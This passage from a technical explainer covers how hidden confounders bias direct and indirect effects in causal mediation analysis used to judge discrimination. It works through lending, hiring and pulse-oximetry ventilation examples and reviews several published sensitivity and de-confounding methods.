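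With separate causes, the bias has no such limit, because each cause adds another 0.08. But those columns assume that the lender responds to ten different hidden causes, each as strongly as to disorganisation. If the ten causes together explained only as much of the variation in interest rates as the single cause does, each would have an effect of about 0.13 instead of 0.4, and the bias with ten mediators would be 0.25.

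### Measuring the strength of a shared cause

The shared cause explains 20% of the leftover variance in each mediator, whatever the value of k. When ten mediators are summed, their separate errors partly cancel, and the shared cause explains 71% of the leftover variance in the sum. A hidden cause that looks weak for any one mediator can therefore be strong for the block.

This affects how analysts should read Zhang and Ding's "robustness value", which plays a role similar to the threshold for ρ in Imai and colleagues' method. It is the smallest share of variance that hidden causes would have to be able to explain in the exposure, the mediators and the outcome to overturn a result. When there are several mediators, Zhang and Ding measure this share for the combination of mediators that the hidden causes explain best. An analyst with ten mediators who thinks no hidden cause explains more than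 20% of any one of them should therefore not be reassured by a robustness value of 50%, because a hidden cause could still explain more than half of the variance in a combination of the ten.

Zhang and Ding also find that when an indirect effect runs through several mediators, an analyst can't in general replace several hidden causes with one combination of them, as is possible in many other problems. One combination can't represent the confounding on every path. A sensitivity analysis that allows for only one hidden cause can therefore miss some of the ways the estimate for a block of mediators could be biased.

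The exact figures in the table depend on the linear model. *Long Story Short* (Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues, 2021) develops a more general theory of omitted-variable bias that covers many common causal quantities and works with machine-learning estimates. It bounds the bias using judgements about how much the omitted variables could explain. The same factors matter as in the linear model, but the result is a range instead of a single figure.

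### When more mediators mean less bias

In the table, the effect of group membership, A, on each mediator is fixed at 0.5, so ten mediators carry ten times as much of A's influence as one. If A's total effect is instead fixed at 0.5 and spread evenly over mediators that share one hidden cause, the bias falls from 0.08 with one mediator to 0.04 with five and 0.03 with ten. It falls because each mediator differs only slightly between the groups, so group 1's finances no longer look like those of much more disorganised people. If each mediator had its own hidden cause, the bias would stay at 0.08.

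The formula also gives a rule for adding one more mediator that shares the hidden cause. If the new mediator has coefficients a′ and l′, and the current bias and g are both positive, the bias rises only if

a′/l′ > (current bias)/g.

With two mediators in the block, the right-hand side is 0.13/0.4, or about a third. A third mediator like the first two has a ratio of 1, so it raises the bias. A third mediator that disorganisation affects strongly (l′ = 2) but group membership hardly affects (a′ = 0.1) has a ratio of 0.05. Adding it cuts the bias from 0.13 to 0.05, because it is mostly a measure of disorganisation.

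The biases from different mediators can also cancel. Suppose group 1 has more missed payments than group 0 but less debt, because banks used to refuse its members credit, and disorganised people have more of both. With a₁ = 0.5, a₂ = −0.5 and both values of l at 0.5, the sum of aⱼlⱼ happens to be zero, so the estimates of the overall direct and indirect effects are correct. The estimates of the separate effects are still wrong, by +0.07 for missed payments and −0.07 for debt.

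*An Assessment and Extension of the Mechanism-Based Approach*, which uses mediators to separate the effects of age, historical period and birth cohort, makes the same point from simulations with four mediators. A more complicated scenario does not necessarily produce more biased estimates, because errors of opposite sign can offset each other. The study concludes that the size of the omitted pathways relative to the included ones matters most.

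Because biases can cancel, removing one can also make the total bias larger. Steiner and Kim (2016), in *The Mechanics of Omitted Variable Bias*, work out what happens when an analyst adjusts for one of two confounders and can't measure the other. To apply this to the effect of a single mediator on the decision, suppose a measured confounder X creates a bias of +0.10 and an unmeasured one creates a bias of −0.08, with every variable scaled to a variance of 1. The total bias is only +0.02, but adjusting for X removes the +0.10 and leaves −0.08.

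Adjusting for X also makes the remaining bias larger. Once X is held fixed, less variation is left in the mediator, and the unmeasured confounder accounts for a larger share of it. If the effect of X on the mediator is 0.5, Steiner and Kim's formula multiplies the remaining bias by 1/(1 − 0.5²), which gives −0.11, so adjusting for one more confounder has made the error five times as large. Adding covariates therefore doesn't guarantee a smaller error. Leaving confounders out is still unwise, because nobody can know that two biases cancel when one of them is unmeasured.

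### Relative and absolute bias

The bias can grow in absolute terms while shrinking relative to the true indirect effect. Suppose a one-unit increase in each mediator in the lender example raises the interest rate by 0.4 points, so each mediator contributes 0.2 points to the true indirect effect. With a shared hidden cause, the bias rises from 0.08 to 0.29 points as k goes from one to ten, but the true indirect effect rises faster, from 0.2 to 2 points. The relative error therefore falls from 40% to 14%.

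The same errors are much larger relative to the direct effect, which is what matters to an applicant who alleges direct discrimination. The true direct effect remains 0.15, so the relative error in its estimate rises from 53% to 190%. A study can estimate fairly accurately how much of a gap runs through finances and still be useless for deciding whether the lender treats similar applicants alike.

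### Choosing how many mediators to measure

So far, each value of k has described a different lender, but an analyst usually studies one lender and has to choose how many of its mediators to include. Suppose the lender uses ten mediators that share one hidden cause, disorganisation, with the same coefficients as before. If the analyst leaves out a mediator, disorganisation still affects the interest rate through it, which makes disorganisation a stronger confounder of the mediators that remain.

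| Mediators included, out of ten | Bias in the indirect effect through them | Estimated direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 1.51 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.08 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.29 | −0.14 |

The bias rises and then falls as mediators are added, and it is smaller with all ten than with one. The estimated direct effect also includes everything that runs through the omitted mediators. With one mediator, the lender's estimated discrimination is ten times the 0.15 points it really adds. With five, the estimate is closer to 0.15 than with ten, but only because disorganisation partly offsets the inflation from the five omitted mediators.

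Including another mediator helps most when the omitted one affects the others, as income did for the lender that ignored credit scores. Suppose each unit of lower income lowers the score by one unit and leads the lender to charge 0.4 points more. Group 1 is half a unit worse on income. If income and the score each have random variation with a variance of 1, analyzing the score alone gives an indirect effect through the score of 0.10 points, when the true effect is zero. Adding income as a second mediator removes this bias.

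These results favour a large block of mediators over a short list when the omitted variables influence the decision. They don't favour adding variables that the lender never considers, unless those variables help to measure the hidden cause.

### The chance of a violation and its size

If an analyst is 90% sure that each of ten mediators has no hidden common cause with the decision, and these judgements are independent, the chance that none of the ten has one is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. But a long list of assumptions need not mean a large error, as with the pairs of variables counted earlier.

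The chance of at least one violation is then 65%. If each violation adds 0.08 to the bias, as with the separate causes, the average bias is 10 × 0.1 × 0.08 = 0.08, the same as from a single mediator that is certain to have a hidden cause.

Independence is also doubtful. If disorganisation is the only threat to any of the mediators, either all ten are sound or none is, and the chance that all are sound stays at 90%. A violation is then much less likely than under independence, but it causes a larger bias, 0.29.

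### Using several mediators to find a shared cause

A hidden cause shared by the mediators makes them correlated among people in the same group. Several methods try to reconstruct the hidden cause from this correlation and adjust for it, and if they work, having more mediators is an advantage.

Yuan and Qu (2023), in *De-confounding causal inference using latent multiple-mediator pathways*, first predict each mediator, the treatment and the outcome from the observed variables. They then look for a common component in the prediction errors, using either a linear factor model or an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data and then tries to rebuild it. They treat this component as a stand-in for the hidden cause, and repeat the steps until the estimates stabilize.

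The method depends on three main assumptions. The hidden cause must come before the treatment. The mediators must be "parallel", meaning that they are unrelated to one another once the analyst accounts for the treatment, the covariates and the hidden cause. The data must either determine the stand-in, for example because there are many mediators, or include at least two mediators that don't affect the outcome. The analyst doesn't need to know which ones. For the lender, these could be entries in a credit file that disorganisation affects but the lender ignores.

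Yuan and Qu tested the method on simulated data in which a hidden cause affected the treatment, every mediator and the outcome. Each mediator contributed 0.5 to the true indirect effect. The table gives the average error in the estimate of that effect with 2,000 people.

| | Two mediators | Five mediators |
|---|---|---|
| True indirect effect | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Error of ordinary linear mediation analysis | 1.13 | 2.73 |
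| Error of Yuan and Qu's factor method | 0.12 | 0.24 |

The error of ordinary linear analysis more than doubled, but it stayed at about 110% of the true effect, which also grew. Yuan and Qu write that the bias accumulates with both the number of mediators and the sample size. For ordinary linear analysis, their figures support only the claim about mediators. With five mediators, increasing the sample from 200 to 2,000 people made the estimate more precise, but its error barely changed, from 2.76 to 2.73.

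The new method was less accurate when the hidden cause had complicated effects that depended on the treatment, which its model didn't allow for. The factor version's error rose from 1.25 with 1,000 people to 1.83 with 3,000, and the autoencoder version's rose from 0.97 to 1.59. Both errors were still below the ordinary method's, which was about 3.5, but an error that grows with more data is a sign that the method is converging to the wrong value.

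*Mediation analysis with unmeasured confounding between parallel mediators and outcome* (Shuai, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar idea with more concrete conditions. A single hidden cause must affect at least three parallel mediators, and t hidden causes require at least 2t + 1 mediators. The method estimates how strongly the hidden cause affects each mediator, then constructs a "pseudo proxy", the part of the hidden cause predictable from the mediators.

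They also require at least one mediator to depend non-linearly on the treatment and covariates. For the lender, this condition would be met if the gap in debt between the groups varied with age. Without such a non-linearity, the pseudo proxy is a weighted sum of variables already in the regression, so adding it changes nothing. Every relationship in the made-up lender example is linear, so the method would fail there even with ten mediators and unlimited data.

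Their simulations had 100, 200 or 300 possible mediators. The hidden cause affected ten of them, and five of those ten affected the outcome. With 1,000 people and strong confounding, the total squared error in the mediators' effects was about 0.03 for the new method and 1.4 for two ordinary ones. The ordinary methods' error hardly changed between 100 and 300 mediators, because the extra mediators had no link to the hidden cause. One of the ordinary methods also wrongly selected five mediators in every setting with 1,000 people and strong confounding, the same number that the hidden cause affected but that had no effect on the outcome.

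The new method was less dependable with only 300 people. With 200 possible mediators and strong confounding, it wrongly selected an average of seven, compared with 5.6 for the better of the ordinary methods. Shuai and colleagues also studied how a genetic variant affects the weight of 287 mice through the activity of 200 genes. After strict corrections for multiple testing, their method found active pathways through two genes, and the ordinary method found a third. They suspect the third is spurious because researchers have linked that gene to brain disease rather than obesity, but the true pathways are unknown.

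For fairness analysis, the parallel structure is the hardest assumption to accept. Income affects credit scores, and a method that assumes parallel mediators may attribute that influence to a hidden cause. Yuan and Qu report that their method still outperformed its competitors in simulations with dependent mediators and was relatively robust in large samples. These methods also can't detect a hidden cause that affects only one mediator and the decision, because it doesn't make the mediators correlated. In the lender example, they address the shared cause but not the separate causes, which can bias the estimates more.

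### Recovering hidden causes from proxies

The method in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Confounders* (Cheng, Guo and Liu, 2022) doesn't need several mediators. It uses covariates that act as noisy proxies for the hidden cause, as a person's job and postcode might reflect their preferences. A neural network estimates the hidden cause from the proxies, treatment, mediator and outcome, and uses it to calculate the effects. Cheng and colleagues assume the proxies capture the hidden cause well enough for the network to recover approximately how all the variables vary together. They acknowledge that this approximation can't support conclusive causal claims.

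The method usually had the smallest error on data adapted from a job-training trial so that the true direct, indirect and total effects were all zero. In one setting with 500 people, its error in the direct effect was 0.001, compared with 0.008 for the best of the older methods. But a method that pulled every estimate towards zero would also do well on this test.

A further experiment gives some reason for suspicion. Cheng and colleagues added noise to the proxies until they contained no information about the hidden cause. With half the people mediated, their method's error in the direct effect was 0.034, compared with 0.056 to 0.060 for the other methods, so the proxies can't have given it that advantage.

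In a separate simulation with non-zero effects, Cheng and colleagues' method improved on the older methods most for the indirect effect and least for the total effect. They infer that the older methods' errors in the direct and indirect effects ran in opposite directions and partly cancelled in the total. The lender formula has the same pattern.

They also applied the method to census data on sex and income, with occupation as the mediator, and attributed a small part of the income gap to occupation. But they used marital status and the other demographic covariates as proxies for a hidden cause that comes before sex in their graph. Some of these covariates may be consequences of sex, as with the relationship variable in FAIRMIND.

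### Counting underlying mediators

Three papers from 2026 extend the search for hidden factors to very large sets of variables. *Factor-Adjusted Multiple Testing for High-Dimensional Individual Mediation Effects* extracts common factors from the variation in the mediators that the exposure doesn't explain, then adjusts for them when testing each mediator. *MediEncoder* and *Causal Mediation Analysis with High-Dimensional Surrogates* treat the factors themselves as the mediators. On that view, a credit file with a hundred entries may contain only three or four mediators, such as income, debt and reliability, so k should be the number of those factors.

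Reducing a hundred entries to four factors simplifies the model but doesn't weaken the assumption. *MediEncoder* still assumes that the mediators and outcome have no hidden common causes beyond the factors it recovers, and none that the treatment affects.

That exclusion is a serious limit when A is race. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Unmeasured Treatment-Induced Confounding* (2026) addresses it with proxies for an unmeasured confounder that the treatment does affect. It applies this method to racial disparities in life satisfaction, with perceived discrimination as the mediator and socioeconomic status as a confounder that race may influence. The paper calls this setting previously unexplored, although Wu and colleagues address a closely related problem using proxies for an unmeasured earlier mediator.

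## How a violation changes a fairness verdict

An error in the split between direct and indirect effects matters most when it changes what a court or regulator would conclude. The analysis can miss direct discrimination, or report it at an employer that ignores sex. It can also attribute an effect to the wrong mediator, which may make an unacceptable criterion look acceptable or a reasonable one look unacceptable. The direction of the error depends on the signs of a few effects, which analysts can often judge even when they can't measure the sizes.

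### Two employers with the same gap

Suppose an engineering firm and a software firm each consider 100 men and 100 women, and the mediator is a master's degree. In each group of 100, 20 people share a characteristic that the analyst hasn't measured, and all 20 have the degree. So do 40 of the other 80 men and 20 of the other 80 women.

At the engineering firm, the hidden characteristic is having a parent in the profession who coaches the applicant for the interview. The firm hires 80% of the men with such a parent, 50% of other men with the degree and 30% of men without it. It treats women the same way, except that it lowers the chances of any woman with the degree by 5 percentage points.

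At the software firm, the hidden characteristic is needing a work visa. Regardless of sex, the firm hires 20% of the people who need a visa. Among those who don't need one, it hires 60% of people with the degree and 30% of people without it.

| | Engineering firm | Software firm |
|---|---|---|
| Hired overall, men and women | 48% and 42% | 40% and 34% |
| Hired with the degree, men and women | 60% and 60% | 47% and 40% |
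| Hired without the degree, men and women | 30% and 30% | 30% and 30% |
| Estimated direct effect | 0 | −4 points |
| True direct effect | −3 points | 0 |

The mediation formula wrongly indicates that the engineering firm doesn't discriminate against women and that the software firm does. Among people with the degree, half of the women have the hidden characteristic, but only a third of the men do. This difference raises women's hiring rate at the engineering firm, which offsets the penalty, and lowers it at the software firm.

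In linear models, the sign of the bias depends on the product of three effects: A on the mediator, the hidden cause on the mediator, and the hidden cause on the decision. If the product is negative, the estimated direct effect is too high, and if it is positive, the estimate is too low. At both firms, being a woman lowers the chance of having the degree, and the hidden cause raises it. The parent improves the chance of being hired, so the product is negative and the estimate misses harm to women. The visa reduces the chance of being hired, so the product is positive and the estimate shows harm that does not exist. The sign of the verdict reverses only if the error is larger than the true effect and has the opposite sign.

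If a hidden common cause of A and the decision occurs more often in group 1 and lowers approval, as with the strict branches in the low-wage region, it makes discrimination against that group look worse than it is.

### Blaming or excusing the wrong mediator

Now suppose that group 1's incomes are $10,000 lower than group 0's and its neighbourhoods are rated 10 points lower. Neither income nor neighbourhood rating affects the other, but family wealth raises both, so within each group an extra $1,000 of income goes with one extra rating point on average.

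One lender ignores income and offers $300 less for each one-point drop in the neighbourhood rating. An analyst without neighbourhood data finds that offers fall by $300 for each $1,000 drop in income, and concludes that income explains the whole $3,000 gap. A court that accepts income as a criterion would excuse the lender, even though the lender used only neighbourhood.

Another lender ignores neighbourhood and offers applicants $300 less for each $1,000 less they earn. This time the analyst has neighbourhood ratings but no incomes. If income accounts for half of the variation in ratings within groups, each extra rating point goes with only $500 more income. The analyst then attributes $1,500 of the gap to neighbourhood and the other $1,500 to direct discrimination, although the lender used only income, an acceptable criterion.

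In both cases, the amount credited to the wrong mediator is

In a linear model, leaving out a mediator shifts the estimated indirect effect through the measured mediator. The size of the shift is the group difference in the measured mediator, times the change in the missing mediator per unit of the measured one (holding group fixed), times the effect of the missing mediator on the decision.

The error disappears if the two mediators are unrelated within groups.

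### Repairing a model with a wrong estimate

Mistakes like these carry over into any attempt to remove the unfair effect. In the "fair world" from which Nabi and colleagues make decisions,

εⱼ⁻ ≤ gⱼ ≤ εⱼ⁺ for every path-specific effect j that people consider unfair.

Here gⱼ is a formula that the analyst evaluates on observed data, and the two limits are usually both zero. The formula equals the path-specific effect only if the identifying assumptions hold, as Nabi and colleagues require. If they fail, the repair sets the wrong quantity to zero.

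At the engineering firm, the estimated direct effect is already zero, so the repair changes nothing. Without the penalty, the firm would have hired 65% of the women with the degree, but in the supposedly fair world it still hires 60%. At the software firm, the repair closes a gap that had nothing to do with sex. If the firm keeps its recruiters and adds 6.7 points to the chances of women with the degree, it creates a direct effect of 4 points in their favour. In general, subtracting an estimated effect leaves the true effect minus the estimate.

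Widening the limits doesn't solve this. They express how much unfairness people will tolerate, and say nothing about how wrong the estimate might be.

If a computer program replaces the recruiters and uses only sex and degree, no hidden cause can affect its decisions directly, so an analyst can check whether it treats men and women with the same degree alike. A program trained on the engineering firm's records would pass this check. It would still underrate women with the degree, because it would have learned from decisions that penalised them.

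Nabi and colleagues also constrain effects on outcomes that no program controls. They describe a child-abuse hotline whose staff decide which families to visit. They treat as unfair both a direct effect of race on that decision and effects of race on whether the agency separates children from their families. Effects through behaviour that predicts abuse may be acceptable. Suppose families in group 1 have more entries in official records, and unrecorded violence at home leads to both more entries and more separations. The product of the three signs is positive, so the estimated direct effect on separations is too low. The repair could then leave group 1 facing unjustified separations.

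### Hidden links between the inputs to a predictor

Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, measure how a predictor corrected for unfairness behaves when its causal model is wrong. They use Kusner and colleagues' standard of counterfactual fairness, under which the protected attribute may not affect the prediction by any route.

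In their main example, race affects law students' college grades and admission test scores, grades also affect test scores, and the aim is to predict first-year results at law school. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Fit a model without hidden causes, and calculate how far each student's grades and score depart from its predictions.
2. Train a predictor on these departures, which should contain no effect of race.
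3. Fit a second model in which the error terms for grades and scores have a chosen correlation p, and use it to work out each student's grades and score had their race been different.
4. Put these values through the original predictor, and average the squared change in its predictions.

Unfairness rose sharply as p moved away from zero, changed little between about 0.1 and 0.9, and rose again near 1. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that a slight model misfit caused the first rise and numerical instability caused the second. They found a similar pattern in a survey of Britain's National Health Service staff, where they predicted health from three measures of satisfaction and searched for the most damaging set of correlations.

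In both datasets, the repaired predictor's unfairness stayed below that of two ordinary predictors, one of which used race. But the ordinary predictors were scored differently, by how far their predictions were from the repaired predictor's. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the repaired predictor would respond less to a change of race than the ordinary ones would.

The test also covers only hidden causes shared by the inputs. In a purely linear model, these would not affect this kind of fairness, which depends only on the total effect of race on test scores. The estimates of the direct effect and the effect through grades would both be wrong, but the errors would cancel. Any unfairness in the experiments must therefore come from non-linear terms or from the fitting procedure. Under a standard that treats some paths as acceptable, the errors could still affect the verdict even in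 a linear model.

### Bounds under limited confounding

In *Causal Fairness Under Unobserved Confounding*, Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023) calculate the range in which direct, indirect and spurious effects could lie when A may share hidden causes with the decision, the mediators and the measured covariates. The spurious effect is the part of a disparity due to confounding.

A parameter Γ limits the strength of these hidden causes, and a value of 1 means there are none. If Γ is 2, then among people with the same covariates, any given value of the hidden cause can be at most twice as common in one group as in the other. Schröder and colleagues rewrite each effect as a combination of quantities that the data determine and quantities that involve only one intervention at a time. They then find the highest and lowest values that Γ allows for the second kind and combine them to get bounds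 on each effect.

The method is easiest to follow for a hidden cause shared only by A and the decision. In the lender example, group 1's approval rates are 10% for weak profiles and 50% for strong ones. With Γ at 2, approval and refusal rates can each at most halve or double. If the lender treated members of group 0 as group 1, it would therefore approve between 5% and 20% of those with weak profiles and between 25% and 75% of those with strong ones. Since 60% of group 0 have strong profiles, the group's overall approval rate would be between 17% and 53%, compared with 44% now.

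| Γ | Direct effect for members of group 0, in points |
|---|---|
| 1 | −10 |
| 1.2 | −15.7 to −4.2 |
| 1.5 | −21.3 to +2.0 |
| 2 | −27 to +9 |

The direct effect stays negative until Γ reaches about 1.39.

The proof of these bounds relaxes the condition on A but keeps the condition on M, that no hidden cause affects both a mediator and the decision. The bounds therefore don't cover carefulness, the parent in the profession or the visa. The proof also assumes that people in one group, had they belonged to the other, would have had the same mediators as that group's actual members. This can be false when A and the mediator share a hidden cause.

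Schröder and colleagues also train a neural network to predict outcomes while keeping the worst-case value of each effect within a chosen limit. The prediction depends only on measured variables, so the training needs to account only for hidden causes of the mediators. The table shows their results on one simulated dataset. The last column gives the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; guessing would give 0.5.

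| Training | Bounds on direct effect | Bounds on indirect effect | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 0.06 to 0.14 | −0.25 to −0.14 | 0.82 |
| Constraint that ignores hidden causes | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.04 to −0.02 | 0.79 |
| Constraint on the worst case | 0.00 to 0.01 | −0.02 to −0.01 | 0.76 |

The worst-case method came closest to zero here, with a modest loss of accuracy. At the next level of confounding tested, its accuracy fell to 0.52, compared with 0.80 for the other two methods. A model with such low accuracy barely distinguishes between people, which leaves little room for unfairness.

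The simulation is also a mild test. Schröder and colleagues increase the "confounding level" by raising the average of the hidden cause, but its variance stays at about 0.02, so almost everyone has nearly the same value. The hidden cause can therefore create little confounding at any level.

Schröder and colleagues then used a US survey of inmates to predict prison sentences for drug offenders, with race as the protected attribute and criminal history as the mediator. The ordinary model tended to predict much longer sentences for non-white people, while the worst-case model predicted similar lengths for both groups. They attribute the difference to historical bias. But they had set the limit on every effect to zero, which pushes the groups' predictions together whether or not the original difference was unfair.

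### People who never enter the data

The inmate survey leaves out everyone who received probation or was never caught. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, argue that this kind of selection breaks the condition on A even when A is birth sex, which is close to random in the whole population.

If the condition held among law school applicants, the men who applied would on average have looked just like the women who applied, had those men been born female. But in the 1950s, many of them would never have reached college as women. Fawkes and colleagues also consider an applicant who earned good grades despite a disability that halved their study time. A model that assumes the condition would predict that this person would have been an average applicant without the disability, when they would probably have been an exceptional one.

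Selection does no harm if the data cover the whole population or a random sample of it. Otherwise, it is harmless only if its effects balance exactly. Fawkes and colleagues test for this balance in the Adult dataset, the census data on income that several fairness studies use. Women make up 33% of the dataset but 50.9% of the US population of the time, so men were about 2.1 times as likely to be included. For the effects to balance, every woman in the data would have to have been 2.1 times as likely to be included if she had been born male. But the dataset includes everyone in the census records who meets certain rules, such as working more than zero hours. A woman who met them was certain to be included, so she could not have been more likely to be included as a man.

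The usual models with independent error terms therefore can't give the right counterfactuals for sex in these data. Fawkes and colleagues point out that this removes the guarantee behind the path-specific effects estimated from the Adult dataset by Chiappa and by Nabi and Shpitser. We can't tell from this argument how far off those estimates are. If women needed more drive than men to get into paid work at the time, and drive also raises pay, the estimates would understate any direct penalty for being a woman.

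The proof assumes that sex is as good as random in the population. Fawkes and colleagues don't extend the proof to race because they doubt that this assumption holds for race in any population. They also show that a predictor that is counterfactually fair under one of these faulty models is guaranteed only to make predictions that are statistically unrelated to the protected attribute in the data. This is a much weaker guarantee than the causal one.

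### Race, oxygen readings and ventilation

Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, study whether pulse oximeters are a source of unfairness in the use of invasive ventilation, in which a machine breathes for the patient through a tube. A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood through the skin. It tends to read too high for people with dark skin, so doctors may underestimate how much help these patients need.

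In the causal graph, race affects two blocks of mediators. M1 contains laboratory results, vital signs and other measurements taken after admission. M2 contains the oximeter reading, the more accurate reading from arterial blood, and the difference between them. M1 affects M2, and race and both blocks affect ventilation. The covariates are age, sex and two scores for health before intensive care. With A set to 1 for Black patients and 0 for white patients, the effect of interest is

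E[Y(1)] − E[Y(1, M1(1), M2(0, M1(1)))].

Zhang and colleagues estimate the effect through M2 alone by combining Black patients' outcomes with the oxygen readings of white patients who had similar values of M1.

| | eICU, many US hospitals | MIMIC-IV, one Boston hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 37,222 | 4,897 |
| Effect on the rate of ventilation, in points | −0.21 (−0.23 to −0.19) | −0.46 (−0.56 to −0.36) |
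| Effect on its duration, in hours | 2.3 (2.2 to 2.5) | 7.4 (6.9 to 7.9) |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the readings hardly affect who receives ventilation but lengthen ventilation for Black patients. When they left out the mediator M1, the estimated disparity could grow or change direction, so the choice of mediators alone could have changed the verdict.

The identification proof assumes that race is as good as random given the covariates, that M1 and M2 have no hidden common causes, that M2 and ventilation have none either, and that a cross-world condition holds. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the effect can't be identified if M1 and M2 share a hidden cause, but they don't calculate how strong a hidden cause would have to be to change the results.

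The severity of a patient's lung injury is a plausible unmeasured confounder, insofar as the measurements in M1 don't capture it. Severe injury lowers the true oxygen level, which tends to widen the gap between the oximeter and the blood test, and it also makes ventilation more likely and longer. Being Black widens the same gap. All three signs are positive, so the estimated effects through the readings would be too high. The extra 2.3 and 7.4 hours would be exaggerated, and the small negative effects on the rate would be too close to zero, which could hide a real tendency to withhold ventilation from Black patients whose oximeters read too high.

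Suppose race adds one percentage point to the oximeter's error and severe lung injury adds 46 hours of ventilation. Injury would account for the whole eICU estimate of 2.3 hours if it were 5 percentage points more common for each extra point of error, since 0.05 × 46 = 2.3. For MIMIC-IV, it would have to be 16 points more common. Differences between hospitals could also affect the eICU estimate if hospitals with more Black patients use less accurate oximeters and ventilate for longer. They can't explain the MIMIC-IV result, which comes from a single hospital.

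Some problems come from the way the study defines its variables:

- M2 includes the true oxygen level, so the effect through M2 can reflect real differences in patients' oxygen as well as the device's error.
- For patients who were never ventilated, the readings run until discharge, when most have recovered. The mediator therefore depends partly on the outcome.
- The study includes only patients with an arterial blood test soon after an oximeter reading. If a falsely reassuring reading makes doctors less likely to order the test, the Black patients in the data may be sicker than the rest.

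The confidence intervals are surprisingly narrow, given that MIMIC-IV has only about 400 Black patients. They may measure the precision of the average over 500 resamples of the data, not of the effect itself. If so, the correct intervals would be about 22 times as wide, and all four would include zero.

One result does fit the device explanation. In both datasets, the extra hours were large among patients whose oximeter read 90% to 95% when their true oxygen level was 10 to 20 points lower. But these patients also had dangerously low oxygen, so lung injury could produce the same pattern.

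### Claims that survive a doubtful assumption

Measuring the raw disparity requires no causal assumption, since the lender's approval rate is 18 percentage points lower for group 1 whatever the reason. Calling this gap the total effect of group membership requires the ignorability condition for A but not the one for M. For both employers, the 6-point gap is the correct total effect even though its split into direct and indirect effects is wrong.

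An analyst who doubts the condition on A can report bounds on the direct effect, along with the value of Γ used to calculate them. For the lender, a range of −27 to +9 points rules out a large advantage for group 1 but doesn't prove discrimination. The threshold of 1.39 can support a claim about the sign. If the most unevenly distributed measured covariate is only 1.2 times as common in one group as in the other, a hidden cause would have to be distributed more unevenly than any measured covariate to change the sign. With real data, the analyst should calculate the threshold from the end of the confidence interval nearest zero, since sampling error and confounding can both move the estimate.

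If the condition on M is in doubt, the estimate can still bound the direct effect on one side, provided every plausible hidden cause has the same sign product. Suppose the lender's only hidden causes resemble carefulness, which improves both finances and approvals. Group 1 has weaker finances, so the product is negative and the direct effect is at least as harmful as the estimated −10 points. The lower bound in the New York mortgage study would also require all hidden causes to have the same sign product, and a single cause like the visa would invalidate it.

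Each of these claims covers only the kind of confounding that the analyst varied. A direct effect that keeps its sign up to a Γ of 1.39 could still reverse because of a weak hidden cause of both finances and approvals. An analyst who doubts both conditions has to vary both at once, and the resulting range will usually be wider than either analysis gives alone.
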